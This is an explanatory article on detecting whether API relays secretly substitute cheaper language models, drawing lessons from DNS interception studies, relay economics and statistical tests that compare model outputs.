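# Detecting whether a hosted AI model has been substituted or proxied: what DNS interception studies can and cannot teach

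## How an intermediary can answer in place of a DNS server or a model provider

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies sell access to their language models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another over the internet. Each company has an official endpoint, an API that it runs itself and where it offers the model under its own name. Many customers instead buy the same access from a relay, a third-party service that takes a customer's request and chooses where to send it. Sellers also call these services gateways, routers or resellers. The customer names a model, pays for it and gets text back, but cannot see the machine that produced the text. Substitution occurs when the relay answers with a model other than the advertised one.

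Researchers who study the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names and addresses, have dealt for years with a similar problem, in which a reply that seems to come from the right server may have come from another machine. They caught many of these impostors by sending test queries from thousands of vantage points, the machines or accounts from which someone makes a measurement. Researchers disagree about whether comparable probing works for hosted models. Some think it can reveal a substituted model. Others trust only cryptographic evidence about which computation ran. A third group thinks auditors should report what a relay delivers without trying to identify the model.

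### From a name to an address

When someone types www.example.com into a browser, the device needs the numerical IP address for that name. It usually has only a stub resolver, a small program that cannot do the whole lookup, so it sends the query to a recursive resolver, a server that does the lookup for many users. The internet service provider normally supplies this server, though users can choose a public one such as Google's at 8.8.8.8.

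*Who Is Answering My Queries* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps in looking up example.com. The recursive resolver first contacts a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. One of those refers it to the servers for example.com, and a server there returns the address. All three servers are authoritative, meaning that each holds the records for its own layer of the directory itself. The recursive resolver sends the address to the device and keeps a copy for the next user. Because of those copies, typically less than 1% of queries require the resolver to contact a root server again, according to the root server operators' *FAQ*.

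The root is the part of DNS that matters most for what follows. Twelve organisations run it under thirteen identities, the letters A to M, and each letter has one IPv4 address and one address of the newer IPv6 kind. These addresses led to 2,003 machines on 11 August 2026, according to the operators' own count as reported by the technology site Make Tech Easier. The machines can share addresses through anycast, in which many sites announce the same address to the networks around them and the routing system carries each query to whichever site it treats as closest. Queries to K-root from Nairobi and Reykjavík will normally reach different sites, and the users cannot choose which. A reply from an unfamiliar machine is therefore not in itself a sign of interference.

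### Three ways to answer in the server's place

Classic DNS has no encryption, according to the terminology standard that the RFC Editor published in 2024. A device on the route can read a query and write a reply to it. It can also forge the reply's return address. In the interception that Liu and colleagues studied, the false reply carries the address of the resolver the user had picked.

Wei and Heidemann (2020), in *Whac-A-Mole*, distinguish three mechanisms. The most common is a proxy in the path, a device that intercepts the query, answers it from its own server, and drops the original so that the real server never receives it. Internet providers, universities and companies do this to their own users, and not always with bad intent. They may want faster answers or less outside traffic, or may be enforcing a legal block.

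In injection, a device beside the network path watches queries as they pass. When it sees a query it is set to target, it immediately sends a reply, while the original query continues to the real server, which also replies. The client accepts the first reply and ignores the other, so the injected reply must arrive before the server's each time. Wei and Heidemann list hackers, internet providers and governments as the likely users, and anyone whose traffic passes the device can be a target. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method, in which the device sends a copy of the query to a different resolver and lets the original continue.

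Unauthorized anycast diverts traffic by manipulating routing. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and a network can announce an address that belongs to someone else. Neighbouring networks that accept the announcement then send it all their traffic for that address, not only DNS queries. The network making the false announcement has little control over which networks accept it.

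In a clear case on 20 June 2025, a network registered to TNS-Plus, a provider in Kazakhstan, announced routes for the addresses of eight of the thirteen root letters, and Uzbektelekom accepted them. For about ninety minutes, some systems in the region sent their root queries to unauthorized servers. According to the operators' report, *June 2025 Route Hijack of Root Server Address Prefixes* (2025), the first alert came two minutes after the bogus routes appeared. The operators believe this was the first documented BGP hijack of root addresses. Wei and Heidemann had already inferred a few cases of third-party anycast from timing and route data, but such inferences are weaker evidence than a bogus announcement in public routing records.

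### One request through a relay

A customer's program reaches a model using the web address of the API, a key that identifies the account, and a model name. To switch from the official endpoint to a relay, the customer changes the address and the key but keeps the model name. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, searched code repositories for this pairing of an outside address with an official model name, and so traced unofficial relays in 187 research papers.

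*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the relay then handles the request. The relay checks the customer's key, which it issued itself. It picks an account from a pool held with the model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. As the answer arrives, the relay passes it back to the customer and records the number of tokens for billing.

Tokens are the units in which a language model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one, and providers set their prices per million of them. The model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token *i* in its vocabulary a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token:

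p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens *j*, and *T* is the sampling temperature. If there are two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 88% of the time at 0.5, and nearly always at temperatures close to zero. The same model can therefore give different answers to the same question even when nothing is wrong, which makes it much harder to check than a directory of addresses.

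Other settings also change the answers. A system prompt is text placed before the user's message that tells the model what role to play or how to format its answer. Quantization means storing the numbers that make up a model with fewer bits each. A model with 70 billion such numbers takes about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 35 at 4 bits, which makes it much cheaper to run but changes some of its answers. Legitimate variation here means differences that an honest service can cause through settings, system prompts, hardware or software, and any test for substitution has to allow for them.

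Most services can also stream the answer, sending each piece as soon as the model has produced it. An outside observer can then measure the time from the request to the first piece (the time to first token) and the time between one piece and the next (the inter-token time).

### What a relay can do with the request

Even an honest relay, which serves the advertised model, may do more than forward traffic. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes in normal operation converting between API formats, reusing stored answers and switching to a fallback model that the customer has accepted.

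A dishonest relay can send every request to a cheaper model while reporting the name of the expensive one. In partial substitution, it does this for only some requests. Wu and colleagues assume that a relay's behaviour may vary by account, by prompt, or by whether it recognises a test, so the substituted requests need not be a random sample, and a test account may receive no substituted responses.

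Other relays use the advertised model but degrade its answers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes silent truncation, in which a relay drops part of a long conversation, or the end of an answer, because of an undisclosed limit. A relay can also insert a system prompt, change the temperature or edit the answer before returning it. The customer has a legitimate complaint in all these cases, but the model has not been substituted, and a test that only compares answers may well report that it has.

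Quantization does not fit neatly into these categories. It requires access to the model's weights, which a relay reselling a proprietary model such as Claude does not have. If a company hosts an openly published model and quantizes it, whether its customers should call that substitution depends on what the company advertised.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind the padlock in a browser, protects a connection between two endpoints and lets the client use a certificate to check that it reached the intended address. When a customer uses a relay, that address is the relay's, so the customer's encrypted connection ends there. The relay decrypts and reads the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to wherever it sends the request next. Both connections can work correctly, but the customer's certificate check doesn't show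 where the relay sends the request. The relay also writes the fields returned with the text, including the model name.

TLS largely rules out two of the DNS mechanisms. An outsider beside the path can neither read the request nor insert a reply into the connection, so injection has no close counterpart in a model API. A relay could imitate the race between DNS replies by sending each request to two models and returning the faster answer, but it would pay for both, which defeats the purpose. A route hijack could carry traffic for an official endpoint to an impostor, as in June 2025, but the impostor would also need a fraudulent certificate for the customer's software to accept the connection.

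The remaining comparison is with the proxy, which differs in a large way because most DNS users never agreed to one, while the relay's customer signed up and paid. The recursive resolver may be a closer match within DNS. The DNS terminology standard has an entry for the "policy-implementing resolver", which changes some of its answers according to a policy, sometimes one the user chose and sometimes one nobody told the user about. Encrypting the connection to such a resolver would not prevent those changes either. DNSSEC can help because it signs the DNS records themselves, but ordinary model answers carry no comparable signatures.

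### Why people use relays, and why substitution can pay

Some people use intermediaries for convenience, since one key and one bill cover models from several companies. Much of the rest of the demand comes from people who are shut out of the official endpoints. Zhang and colleagues cite high prices, payment barriers and regional limits. For example, OpenAI's API is not directly available in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic forbids sales in regions it does not support. According to The Information's *How China's Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, one occupant of an office building in Beijing's Haidian District counted six of its roughly 30 tenants selling Chinese customers access to Claude and other models.

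*这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026), an article in China News Weekly (中国新闻周刊), quotes one operator's estimate that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan is enough to start reselling access to AI models. Another operator says illegal resellers register or buy subscription accounts in bulk, pool them behind a server abroad, and sell access through a standard API far below the official price. Sellers quote their prices as a multiple of the official price, so at 0.1 a customer pays ten cents for a dollar's worth of tokens. Some go as low as 0.03. On 8 June 2026, China's Ministry of State Security warned that some relays pass off low-end models as high-end ones.

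A relay that sells access below the official price can make a profit by sending only some of its traffic to a cheaper model. Suppose it pays the official price of $10 per million tokens and charges $8 to match its rivals, while a cheaper model would cost it $1. If it always serves the advertised model, it loses $2 per million tokens. If it swaps a fraction *f* of the traffic, its cost per million falls to 10 − 9*f* dollars, so it breaks even at about 22% and makes $2.50 at half. A customer who mostly gets the real model is also less likely to complain.

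A relay with pooled or stolen accounts may pay almost nothing for the genuine model, so it can sell access cheaply without substituting another model. A low price is therefore a reason for suspicion, but not proof of substitution. In the first round of tests by Wu and colleagues, three of the ten low-price relays showed no detectable difference from official answers.

### False alarms and power

A substitution test's false-alarm rate is how often it flags an honest service, and its power is how often it flags one that substitutes the model. If 100 of 1,000 relays substitute the model, a test with a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 80% would flag 80 of them and miss 20. It would also flag 45 of the 900 honest relays, so 36% of the 125 flagged relays would be honest despite the low false-alarm rate.

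Substitution is harder to detect when a relay swaps only some requests. If it swaps one request in ten at random and a tester sends 20 questions, there is a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) that every answer comes from the genuine model, in which case no analysis of the answers can reveal the substitute. Even when the sample includes swapped answers, they have to differ enough from genuine ones to be detected. Wu and colleagues mixed real answers from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and ran their test on 1,000 simulated services for each mixture. The test flagged every service when all the answers came from Luna, 77.7% when half did and 4.0% when a quarter did. It raised no false alarms when all the answers came from Astra, but Wu and colleagues don't treat that zero as a general false-alarm rate, because the simulations repeatedly drew on the same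 small pool of answers.

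## How DNS studies find proxied, injected and delayed answers

Someone testing a DNS root server has an advantage over someone testing a relay. The root operators publish their sites' locations and name their machines by consistent patterns, so the tester knows roughly what a genuine reply looks like before sending a query. Wei and Heidemann used that knowledge to look for spoofed answers, meaning answers that come from a third party instead of the real server, whatever the motive. They examined more than six years of records, and for one week they could also check their conclusions against a root server's own log.

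### Server IDs and the spoofers that do not hide

The records come from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices, called probes, that volunteers connect to their own networks. Every probe automatically tests all thirteen root services, and RIPE Atlas publishes the results, so Wei and Heidemann did not need to send their own queries. Their data run from February 2014 to May 2020. Over that period, the number of vantage points grew from about 7,500 to about 11,000.

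Every four minutes, a probe sends each root service a hostname.bind query, which the server answers with its ID. It also sends a ping every four minutes, a short message that the machine at the other end echoes back, to measure the round-trip time. Every half hour it runs a traceroute, which lists the routers along the path. Wei and Heidemann sampled four random hours from each month. Each hour gave them about 15 server IDs, 15 pings and two traceroutes for each pair of probe and root service.

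Wei and Heidemann relied mainly on server IDs to find spoofed replies. At A-root, for example, an ID starts with "nnn1-", followed by three letters for the site and a number, so nnn1-lax2 is a machine in Los Angeles and nnn1-lon3 is one in London. They wrote a pattern for each operator's IDs and flagged any reply that matched none of them. Some of the flagged replies were hostnames from the network of Comcast, an American provider. Others were just "hosting", "sawo" or "DNS13". Wei and Heidemann call the machines behind such replies overt spoofers because their replies don't imitate a root server's ID.

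This rule depends only on who answered. A proxy may well return the right address for an ordinary website, and then neither the customer nor a check of the address will detect it. The same proxy can be detected when it answers the identity query with its own name.

Traceroutes then helped narrow down the mechanism. Unauthorized anycast diverts all traffic for an address, so DNS replies and pings should take equally long, and the last router before the destination should be one that no genuine path uses. Wei and Heidemann attributed spoofed vantage points that did not fit this pattern to a proxy or injection, which together accounted for 87% to 100% of cases throughout the period. They could not distinguish the two from the probe's side because injection produces two replies to one query and RIPE Atlas data preserve only one.

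On 3 May 2020, 192 of the 10,882 active vantage points (1.76%) received spoofed answers, and another 260 received no answer. The spoofed share had been 0.7% in February 2014. Volunteers kept adding probes, so the rise could have come from a change in who was taking part. Wei and Heidemann therefore repeated the count with the 3,000 vantage points that appeared most often over the whole period. The spoofed share in that group rose from 0.5% to 1.4%, so a real increase is the more likely explanation.

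Most of the affected vantage points (83% in 2020) saw spoofed answers for all thirteen services, as one would expect from a device that intercepts DNS traffic in general. The share of vantage points affected varied widely by country and network. In 2019 it was highest in Indonesia (23 of 87) and Iran (48 of 198), while inside Comcast's network only 2 of 322 were affected. A tester with one Comcast connection would almost certainly have concluded that Comcast's customers reach the real root servers, and would have been right about nearly all of them.

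### A test for spoofers that copy the right name

A more careful spoofer could return a server ID copied from a real root server. To find such cases, Wei and Heidemann assumed that the spoofer would intercept DNS queries but let pings through to the real server. The queries and pings would then travel to different machines and take different amounts of time.

For each hour they took the median DNS time, *D*, and the median ping time, *P*. They also worked out the median absolute deviation of each, *m*(D) and *m*(P), which is the median distance of the individual times from their own median and so measures how noisy they are. They flagged a vantage point with a normal-looking server ID only if the gap between the medians passed all three of these checks:

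|D − P| > 0.2 × the smaller of D and P

|D − P| > 3 × the larger of m(D) and m(P)

|D − P| > 10 ms

Suppose the median DNS reply takes 62 ms and the median ping takes 21 ms, with deviations of 3 ms and 2 ms. The test flags this vantage point because the 41 ms gap exceeds all three thresholds, which are 4.2 ms (20% of the ping time), 9 ms (three times the 3 ms deviation) and 10 ms. If the medians stay the same but the DNS deviation is 15 ms, the noise threshold rises to 45 ms and the test no longer flags the vantage point.

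The test can also miss longer delays when the server is far away. If DNS replies take 175 ms and pings take 150 ms, the 25 ms gap exceeds the 10 ms minimum but not 20% of the ping time, which is 30 ms, so the test doesn't flag it. It would flag the same gap at a vantage point close to the server.

Wei and Heidemann also left out measurements in which the server ID showed that the query had moved to another site, because such a move changes the travel time even without interference. With these precautions, the test flagged 19 vantage points (0.17%) on 3 May 2020. Wei and Heidemann still counted all 19 among the valid answers because of what they had found in the server log.

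### What the server's own log showed

The log covers 10 to 16 January 2019 and came from B-Root, which is run by Wei and Heidemann's institute at the University of Southern California. Queries that a proxy dropped should be missing from the log, while those that met an injecting device should appear.

The matching was approximate. For privacy, the log scrambles the last part of each internet address, so Wei and Heidemann looked for a hostname.bind query from the same block of 256 addresses within four minutes. They did this for 28 sample hours. The results for one hour on 10 January were typical:

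| Result at the vantage point | Vantage points | Found in B-Root's log |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofed answer | 142 | 3 |
| No answer | 241 | 47 |
| Neither | 8,598 | 8,399 |

Queries from 139 of the 142 spoofed vantage points never reached the server. Two of those 139 looked like unauthorized anycast, which leaves 137 probable proxies. The three whose queries did arrive may be cases of injection or false alarms. Checking for a second reply at the probe would have settled which, but Wei and Heidemann could not change the probes' software to record one.

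Across the 28 hours, between 96% and 99% of the vantage points flagged as spoofed were missing from the log. This is the share of flags that were correct, although Wei and Heidemann call it the true-positive rate, or recall, which normally means a test's power. The false-alarm rate was at most 3 in about 8,400 vantage points whose queries reached B-Root.

The test's power is harder to estimate, because the log also had no match for 199 vantage points that had seemed normal. Wei and Heidemann suggest that the recorded addresses of these vantage points were out of date, or that they had more than one internet connection and the query went out through another one. These seem the most likely explanations, and if they account for all 199, the test missed almost nothing. But if all 199 were behind spoofers that copied server IDs, the test caught only 139 of 338, or 41%.

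The delay test, by contrast, flagged 13 vantage points in the same hour, and the queries of all 13 were in the log. DNS was slower than ping for twelve of them, by about 40 ms on average, and about 10 ms faster for the thirteenth, perhaps because a router on the way gave pings low priority. Wei and Heidemann had built the test to find covert spoofers, but since these queries had arrived, they named the networks covert delayers. A third party may be processing the DNS traffic before passing it on.

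Without the log, those 13 vantage points would have looked like good evidence of hidden spoofing, because the delays were large and steady and the test had been designed to ignore noise. Spoofing was the wrong explanation even though the measurement was sound. The response times of hosted models can just as easily be misread, and an outside tester can't normally check the corresponding log of a relay's traffic because it belongs to the model provider.

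### Running the server at the far end

Few researchers have access to a root server's logs. Liu and colleagues collected their own server logs by registering four domain names and running the authoritative servers for them. They were studying a different part of the lookup, between the user and a public recursive resolver. Their clients sent queries to Google, OpenDNS, Dynamic DNS and a little-known resolver that the team had set up for comparison.

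Each query asked for a unique name containing a random code for the client and a label for the intended resolver. No resolver could have cached the answer, so whichever one handled the query had to contact the researchers' server, which recorded where the request came from.

Suppose a client sends a query to Google. If only a Google resolver contacts the server, the lookup was normal. If the only request comes from another resolver, a device on the path has redirected the query. If the same request arrives from both Google and another resolver, the device has sent out a copy and let the original continue. If the client receives an answer although no resolver contacted the server, the interceptor has made up the answer.

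The hard part is telling which resolvers are Google's, because Google's resolvers contact other servers from many addresses besides the one that users query. Liu and colleagues identified the owners of addresses from administrative DNS records, which worked for 85% of the addresses they saw. They concede that an interceptor could falsify such records.

They needed clients in many networks. A commercial proxy network gave them 36,173 addresses in 173 countries, but it could carry DNS only over TCP, which sets up a connection before sending data. Most DNS traffic uses UDP, which sends single messages without setting one up and is easier to intercept. A security company then added their test to a debugging tool in its mobile app, with the users' consent. This gave them another 112,305 addresses, mostly in China, and let them test both protocols.

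Of the 3,047 networks tested, 259 (8.5%) intercepted queries. The share of queries intercepted depended heavily on what the clients sent and to whom, so a study with only one set-up would have found a very different rate. In the mainly Chinese sample, interceptors caught 27.9% of UDP queries to Google but only 7.3% of those sent over TCP. They caught 9.8% of UDP queries to the researchers' own obscure resolver. In the worldwide sample, which used only TCP, they caught 0.66% of queries to Google.

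Liu and colleagues could also check the answers, because their server computed a different one for each query. In the worldwide sample, all but one of the intercepted queries still returned the correct answer, so a tester who only compared answers would have missed nearly all of the interception. The researchers had chosen harmless names, though, which gave a censor no reason to interfere.

Speed would not have been a reliable sign either. Over TCP, about 70% of redirected queries came back faster than normal ones and 30% more slowly. When a device had copied the query to a second resolver, the copy reached the researchers' server before the original in 84.6% of 17,239 such lookups to Google.

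Later studies simplified the design by putting the log entry into the answer. *Forward to Hell?* (2025) describes weekly scans of the internet's open DNS servers in which the researchers' own server returns two addresses. One never changes, so any alteration shows tampering. The other is the address of the machine that contacted the server, which the scanner can compare with the address it queried.

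### Locating the interceptor

In *Home is Where the Hijacking is*, Randall, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied how to identify who intercepts a DNS query, not just whether someone does. They began after one of them found that she could not reach any public resolver from her home. Their method uses only standard diagnostic queries and needs no server log.

Like Wei and Heidemann's study, it first checks the identity of the server that answers. Each probe sends Cloudflare, Google, Quad9 and OpenDNS queries that should return the answering server's location or address. Cloudflare normally replies with an airport code, and one probe received SFO, for San Francisco. Another received an error message and a third received an unrelated hostname, so something had intercepted both probes' queries.

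To find out whether the home router was responsible, the researchers had the probe send version.bind, a query that returns the name of a machine's DNS software, to the router's public address and to the public resolvers. If the same string comes back from all of them, the router is answering in the resolvers' place. The probe with the unrelated hostname received "unbound 1.9.0" from its router, from Cloudflare and from Google. A reply from the router alone would not show interception, since some routers answer DNS queries from outside without intercepting queries meant for other resolvers.

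If the router is ruled out as the interceptor, the probe sends an ordinary query to an address that the internet does not route. The query should get no further than the provider's network, so an answer means that the interceptor is inside that network. The lack of an answer proves little, because the interceptor could be further away or could discard queries to such addresses.

Randall and colleagues ran the test on RIPE Atlas, where more than 9,600 probes responded. They found interception at 220 of them and traced 49 of those cases to the home router. The researcher's own trouble came from a router model that Comcast and other providers rent to customers. Its optional malware filter redirects DNS queries, and a bug seemed to make some of the routers redirect all queries without notifying the user.

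Eight of the 49 routers returned a string from Pi-hole, an ad-blocking program, so their owners had probably set up the interception. The identity query correctly showed that another machine was answering, but it could not show whether the customer had agreed to that. Proving that a relay had used a different model would also not show whether the customer had agreed to the change.

The method detects devices that intercept every query to a resolver. Randall and colleagues point out that it would miss a device that let the diagnostic queries through and intercepted the rest.

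### Questions that a root server never answers

In November 2021, users in Mexico could not reach WhatsApp and Facebook. According to *Intercept and Inject* (Nosyk, Lone and colleagues, 2023), a routing error had made K-root's site in Guangzhou, meant only for networks in China, reachable from abroad. Queries from Mexico travelled there, and a device on the way injected false answers to those containing certain names.

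Meta engineers sent K-root an identity query from a RIPE Atlas probe in Mexico and received the correct ID of its Guangzhou server. When they sent K-root a query about a Facebook server from the same probe, they received an address belonging to Twitter. Wei and Heidemann's rule would have classified this probe as normal because the root server was genuine and the injecting device reacted only to sensitive names, ignoring the identity query. According to RIPE Atlas records, 57 probes in 15 countries had reached the Guangzhou site before anyone reported the problem.

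For their own measurements, Nosyk and colleagues relied on the fact that a root server only gives referrals. If a reply to a query for google.com contains an actual answer, it must have come from somewhere else, even if the answer is correct. They also requested the server ID in the same query, so that each reply would include both the answer and the identity of the machine that sent it.

From February to October 2022, each available probe sent 312 queries every twelve hours, one for each combination of thirteen root services, two kinds of internet address, two transport protocols, two record types and three names. The names were google.com, facebook.com and ripe.net, which served as a control because censors were unlikely to care about it.

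Nosyk and colleagues call every such answer injected, whether or not the original query went on to the root server. Their counts therefore include proxied answers as well as those injected in the narrower sense. These answers made up 0.82% of responses and appeared at 1,010 of the 14,335 probes (7.05%). None had a valid root server ID, and in 78% the ID was blank.

The answers were often correct. Of the IPv4 addresses returned, 89.6% of those for google.com belonged to Google, and 49% of those for facebook.com belonged to Facebook. As in the study by Liu and colleagues, checking whether the answers were correct would have missed much of the interference.

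The name in the query had the largest measured effect. The odds of a third party answering were six times as high for facebook.com as for ripe.net, and three and a half times as high over UDP as over TCP. In Iran 97% of the probes were affected and in China 83%, compared with Wei and Heidemann's figures of 24% and 11% for 2019. Some of that difference may reflect real change over three years and the longer observation period. But censors have no reason to make their devices react to hostname.bind, so I expect the choice of query to explain a good part of it.

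### How common interception is now

The 7% counts every probe that received even one spoofed answer in nine months, while Wei and Heidemann's 1.7% comes from snapshots of single hours, so the two figures don't show that spoofing has quadrupled. The weekly figure, which Nosyk's summary of *Intercept and Inject* puts at 3% to 4% of probes, is more comparable. It is still about twice the earlier rate, but *Intercept and Inject* used test names that provoke interference.

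More recent studies have measured related things but do not replace either number. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (Nosyk, Tashiro and colleagues, 2025) examined how the probes' local resolvers answered queries for popular websites on a single day in February 2024. The analysis is complicated because many of these names have no single correct address. At least 69% of the probes in China and Iran received false answers for Facebook and Instagram. The study gives no worldwide rate of interception.

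In *Who Resolves Your DNS?*, Thiagarajan and Bustamante (2026) ran their own authoritative server and had RIPE Atlas probes look up names on it in October 2025. In 39.8% of 16,636 observations, the probe's resolver was in a different network from the probe. Many people choose Google's resolver or have a provider that outsources DNS resolution, so this figure is not a rate of interception.

Their data show that a simple address mismatch is now weak evidence of interception. Among resolvers with a public address, the address facing the user differed from the one facing the authoritative server in 91.7% of observations. Forwarding to another company can cause this, but so can a single operator that uses separate machines for the two jobs. A tester who treated every mismatch as interception would report it in nearly all of these cases, so Liu and colleagues put much effort into working out who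 owned each address.

Unauthorized anycast still seems rare, though it can persist. A February 2026 presentation on monitoring the DNS root (Cisco, 2026) describes a routing hijack that predates the one in June 2025. It lasted more than a year and was still under way in the summer of 2024. Only two route-monitoring points, both in India, detected it, and only three RIPE Atlas probes were sending DNS queries through the network responsible.

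The best available figures for spoofing at the root are therefore still those for May 2020 and for 2022.

### Who hosts the probes

None of these percentages describes the internet as a whole. RIPE Atlas had 14,405 vantage points in 183 countries by April 2026, but their distribution depends on who volunteers. On the day in 2024 that Nosyk, Tashiro and colleagues studied, Germany and the United States together had 28% of the active devices, while 32 countries had one each. Randall and colleagues also warn of a "geek bias". People who host a measuring device for fun are more likely than other people to run Pi-hole, and probably more likely to notice and replace a faulty router. These habits bias the results in opposite directions, by unknown amounts.

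Some national rates are uncertain because they come from few vantage points. Tanzania's 20% in Wei and Heidemann's ranking for 2019 comes from two spoofed vantage points out of ten. Some probes' stated locations are also wrong. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (Izhikevich, Du and colleagues, 2024, since updated with data to April 2026) found at least 731 probes (2.4%) whose stated location was physically impossible at some point after January 2019.

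*Not All Roads Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that three of the four commercial VPN services it examined (ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark) intercept their customers' DNS queries, whichever resolver the customer selects. A researcher who used these services as vantage points abroad could mistake the VPN's interception for interception in the country being studied.

### What a careful spoofer could still hide

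Wei and Heidemann say their methods would not stop a sophisticated adversary. Such an adversary could copy a valid server ID, which takes no special access, and then adjust its timing to match a ping to the real server. It can add delay by waiting before it replies, but it can't remove delay, because a message needs a minimum time to cover the distance.

Light in a fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 ms of the query has come from at most 1,000 km away. Izhikevich and colleagues used this limit to check where probes were. One probe listed in Germany received replies from root servers in Bangkok in less than 10 ms, so its owner had clearly moved it without updating its listed location.

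The limit is less helpful for catching spoofers, because most of them are closer to the user than the real server is. When Wei and Heidemann compared times on 24 August 2019, about 85% of the spoofed vantage points received an answer before a ping could return from the real root server. Those spoofers could have passed both tests by copying the real server's ID and waiting briefly before they answered. Only a log at the real server would then have shown that the query never arrived.

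## The view that probes from outside can reveal a substituted model

Someone testing a relay has no published list of server IDs to check against and no log at the far end. Some researchers think the answers alone can still reveal a substitute. They look for a fingerprint, a pattern in a model's answers that tends to distinguish it from other models. They compare the suspect service's answers with those from a reference, either the official endpoint or a copy of the model they run themselves.

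Supporters of this view point out that two models trained on different data assign different probabilities to the next token. Those differences affect the text, which a relay has to deliver to get paid. One answer may provide almost no evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If each new answer multiplies the chance of confusing two models by 0.7, ten answers multiply it by about 0.03 and twenty by less than 0.001. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves that the error of its own test falls exponentially in this way whenever the test's average score differs between the two models.

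A relay might try to make the cheap model imitate the expensive one. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, argues that a substitute with the same spread of answers to any everyday question would be close to the advertised model, so the relay would save little by using it. This argument holds only if the relay can't tell which questions are tests, because otherwise it could forward those to the genuine model instead of imitating it.

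A customer with an API key can also start probing from outside immediately, without anyone's cooperation and often for less than a dollar, whereas cryptographic evidence has to come from whoever runs the model.

### Why asking for a name fails

Wei and Heidemann caught spoofers with a query that returns the server's ID. The obvious counterpart is to ask the model its name, a kind of query security researchers call banner grabbing. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) lists models that misidentified themselves. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini claimed to be GPT-4, OpenChat 3.5 claimed to be ChatGPT, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B named DeepMind. A relay could serve any of these models as advertised and still fail the test. They are small and old, though, and newer models may do better.

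An operator sets a DNS server's ID in its software, whereas a model generates the name it gives like any other text, based on its training and the system prompt. A relay operator who wants GPT-6 Luna to call itself GPT-6 Astra can write that in the system prompt. Copying a server ID is just as easy. The overt spoofers in the DNS study did not do it, but a dishonest relay operator has a much stronger reason to fake a model's name.

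Even a truthful name may not be specific enough. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, point out that asking a model to identify itself misses changes in size, version or quantization.

False replies can still help identify a model. When Pasquini and colleagues asked models how large their training sets were, the models often made up an answer, but the made-up answers differed between versions. Much of the later work relies on the same observation, that a model's habits and mistakes identify it better than its claims do.

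### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents an early method. It tests only whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source and does not identify the model.

The auditor takes 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles and has both the reference and the suspect API continue each fragment ten times. For every pair of continuations of the same fragment, software counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then combines three averages:

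D = (similarity within the reference's answers) + (similarity within the API's answers) − 2 × (similarity between the two sets)

Suppose two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two API answers at 14, and a reference answer and an API answer at 10. D is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If the same model had written all the answers, the three averages would be about equal and D close to zero. To see how large D can become by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates D each time. A real difference should give a larger D than nearly all of the shuffles.

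Gao and colleagues first tried this on open models they had altered themselves, by quantizing them or adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The median power was 77.4%. The test also detected every swap between different models except within Meta's Llama family, where its power against a swap between the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 was only 75%. A relay operator trying to save money without attracting attention might well choose such a swap.

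In the summer of 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, and 11 failed. To allow for some legitimate variation, an endpoint failed only if it differed from Meta's published weights at both of two levels of precision. Each test cost no more than a dollar. All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed, while those of Microsoft's Azure and of Together AI, which one of the researchers had co-founded, passed.

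A failed test showed that the answers differed from those of Meta's weights, but not why. Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity could have been serving another model, but it could also have been using a lower temperature, which makes output less varied. Sample answers suggested that its output was less varied than it should have been.

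Sending the same fragment ten times is conspicuous. The rank-based uniformity test that Zhu and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, sends each prompt to the API only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. In exchange, the auditor has to run a genuine copy of the model locally:

1. The auditor sends 100 different prompts to the API and collects one answer to each.
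2. The local copy answers each prompt 100 times.
3. The local copy also scores every answer. At each step it ranks all possible tokens by probability, with the likeliest at rank 1. An answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so unexpected wording gives a high score.
4. The auditor finds the position of the API's answer among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37.

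When the API runs the same model, its answer is just one more draw from the same source, and the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If another model is answering, they bunch up. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures the departure from an even spread:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r(i))²

Here *n* is the number of prompts and r(i) is the *i*-th smallest position. The more the positions bunch up, the larger the sum.

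Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over substitution rates from 0% to 100% of requests. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for models quantized to 4 bits, but only between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions, so the test could not reliably detect the 8-bit versions.

It did handle a trivial formatting difference better than Model Equality Testing. One provider's API left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and Model Equality Testing flagged the endpoint in every trial. After the researchers restored the space, it flagged the endpoint in only 21% of trials.

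The need for a local copy is the main restriction. It rules out Claude, GPT and other proprietary models, which many customers of unofficial relays want to buy.

### Recognising a model by its habits

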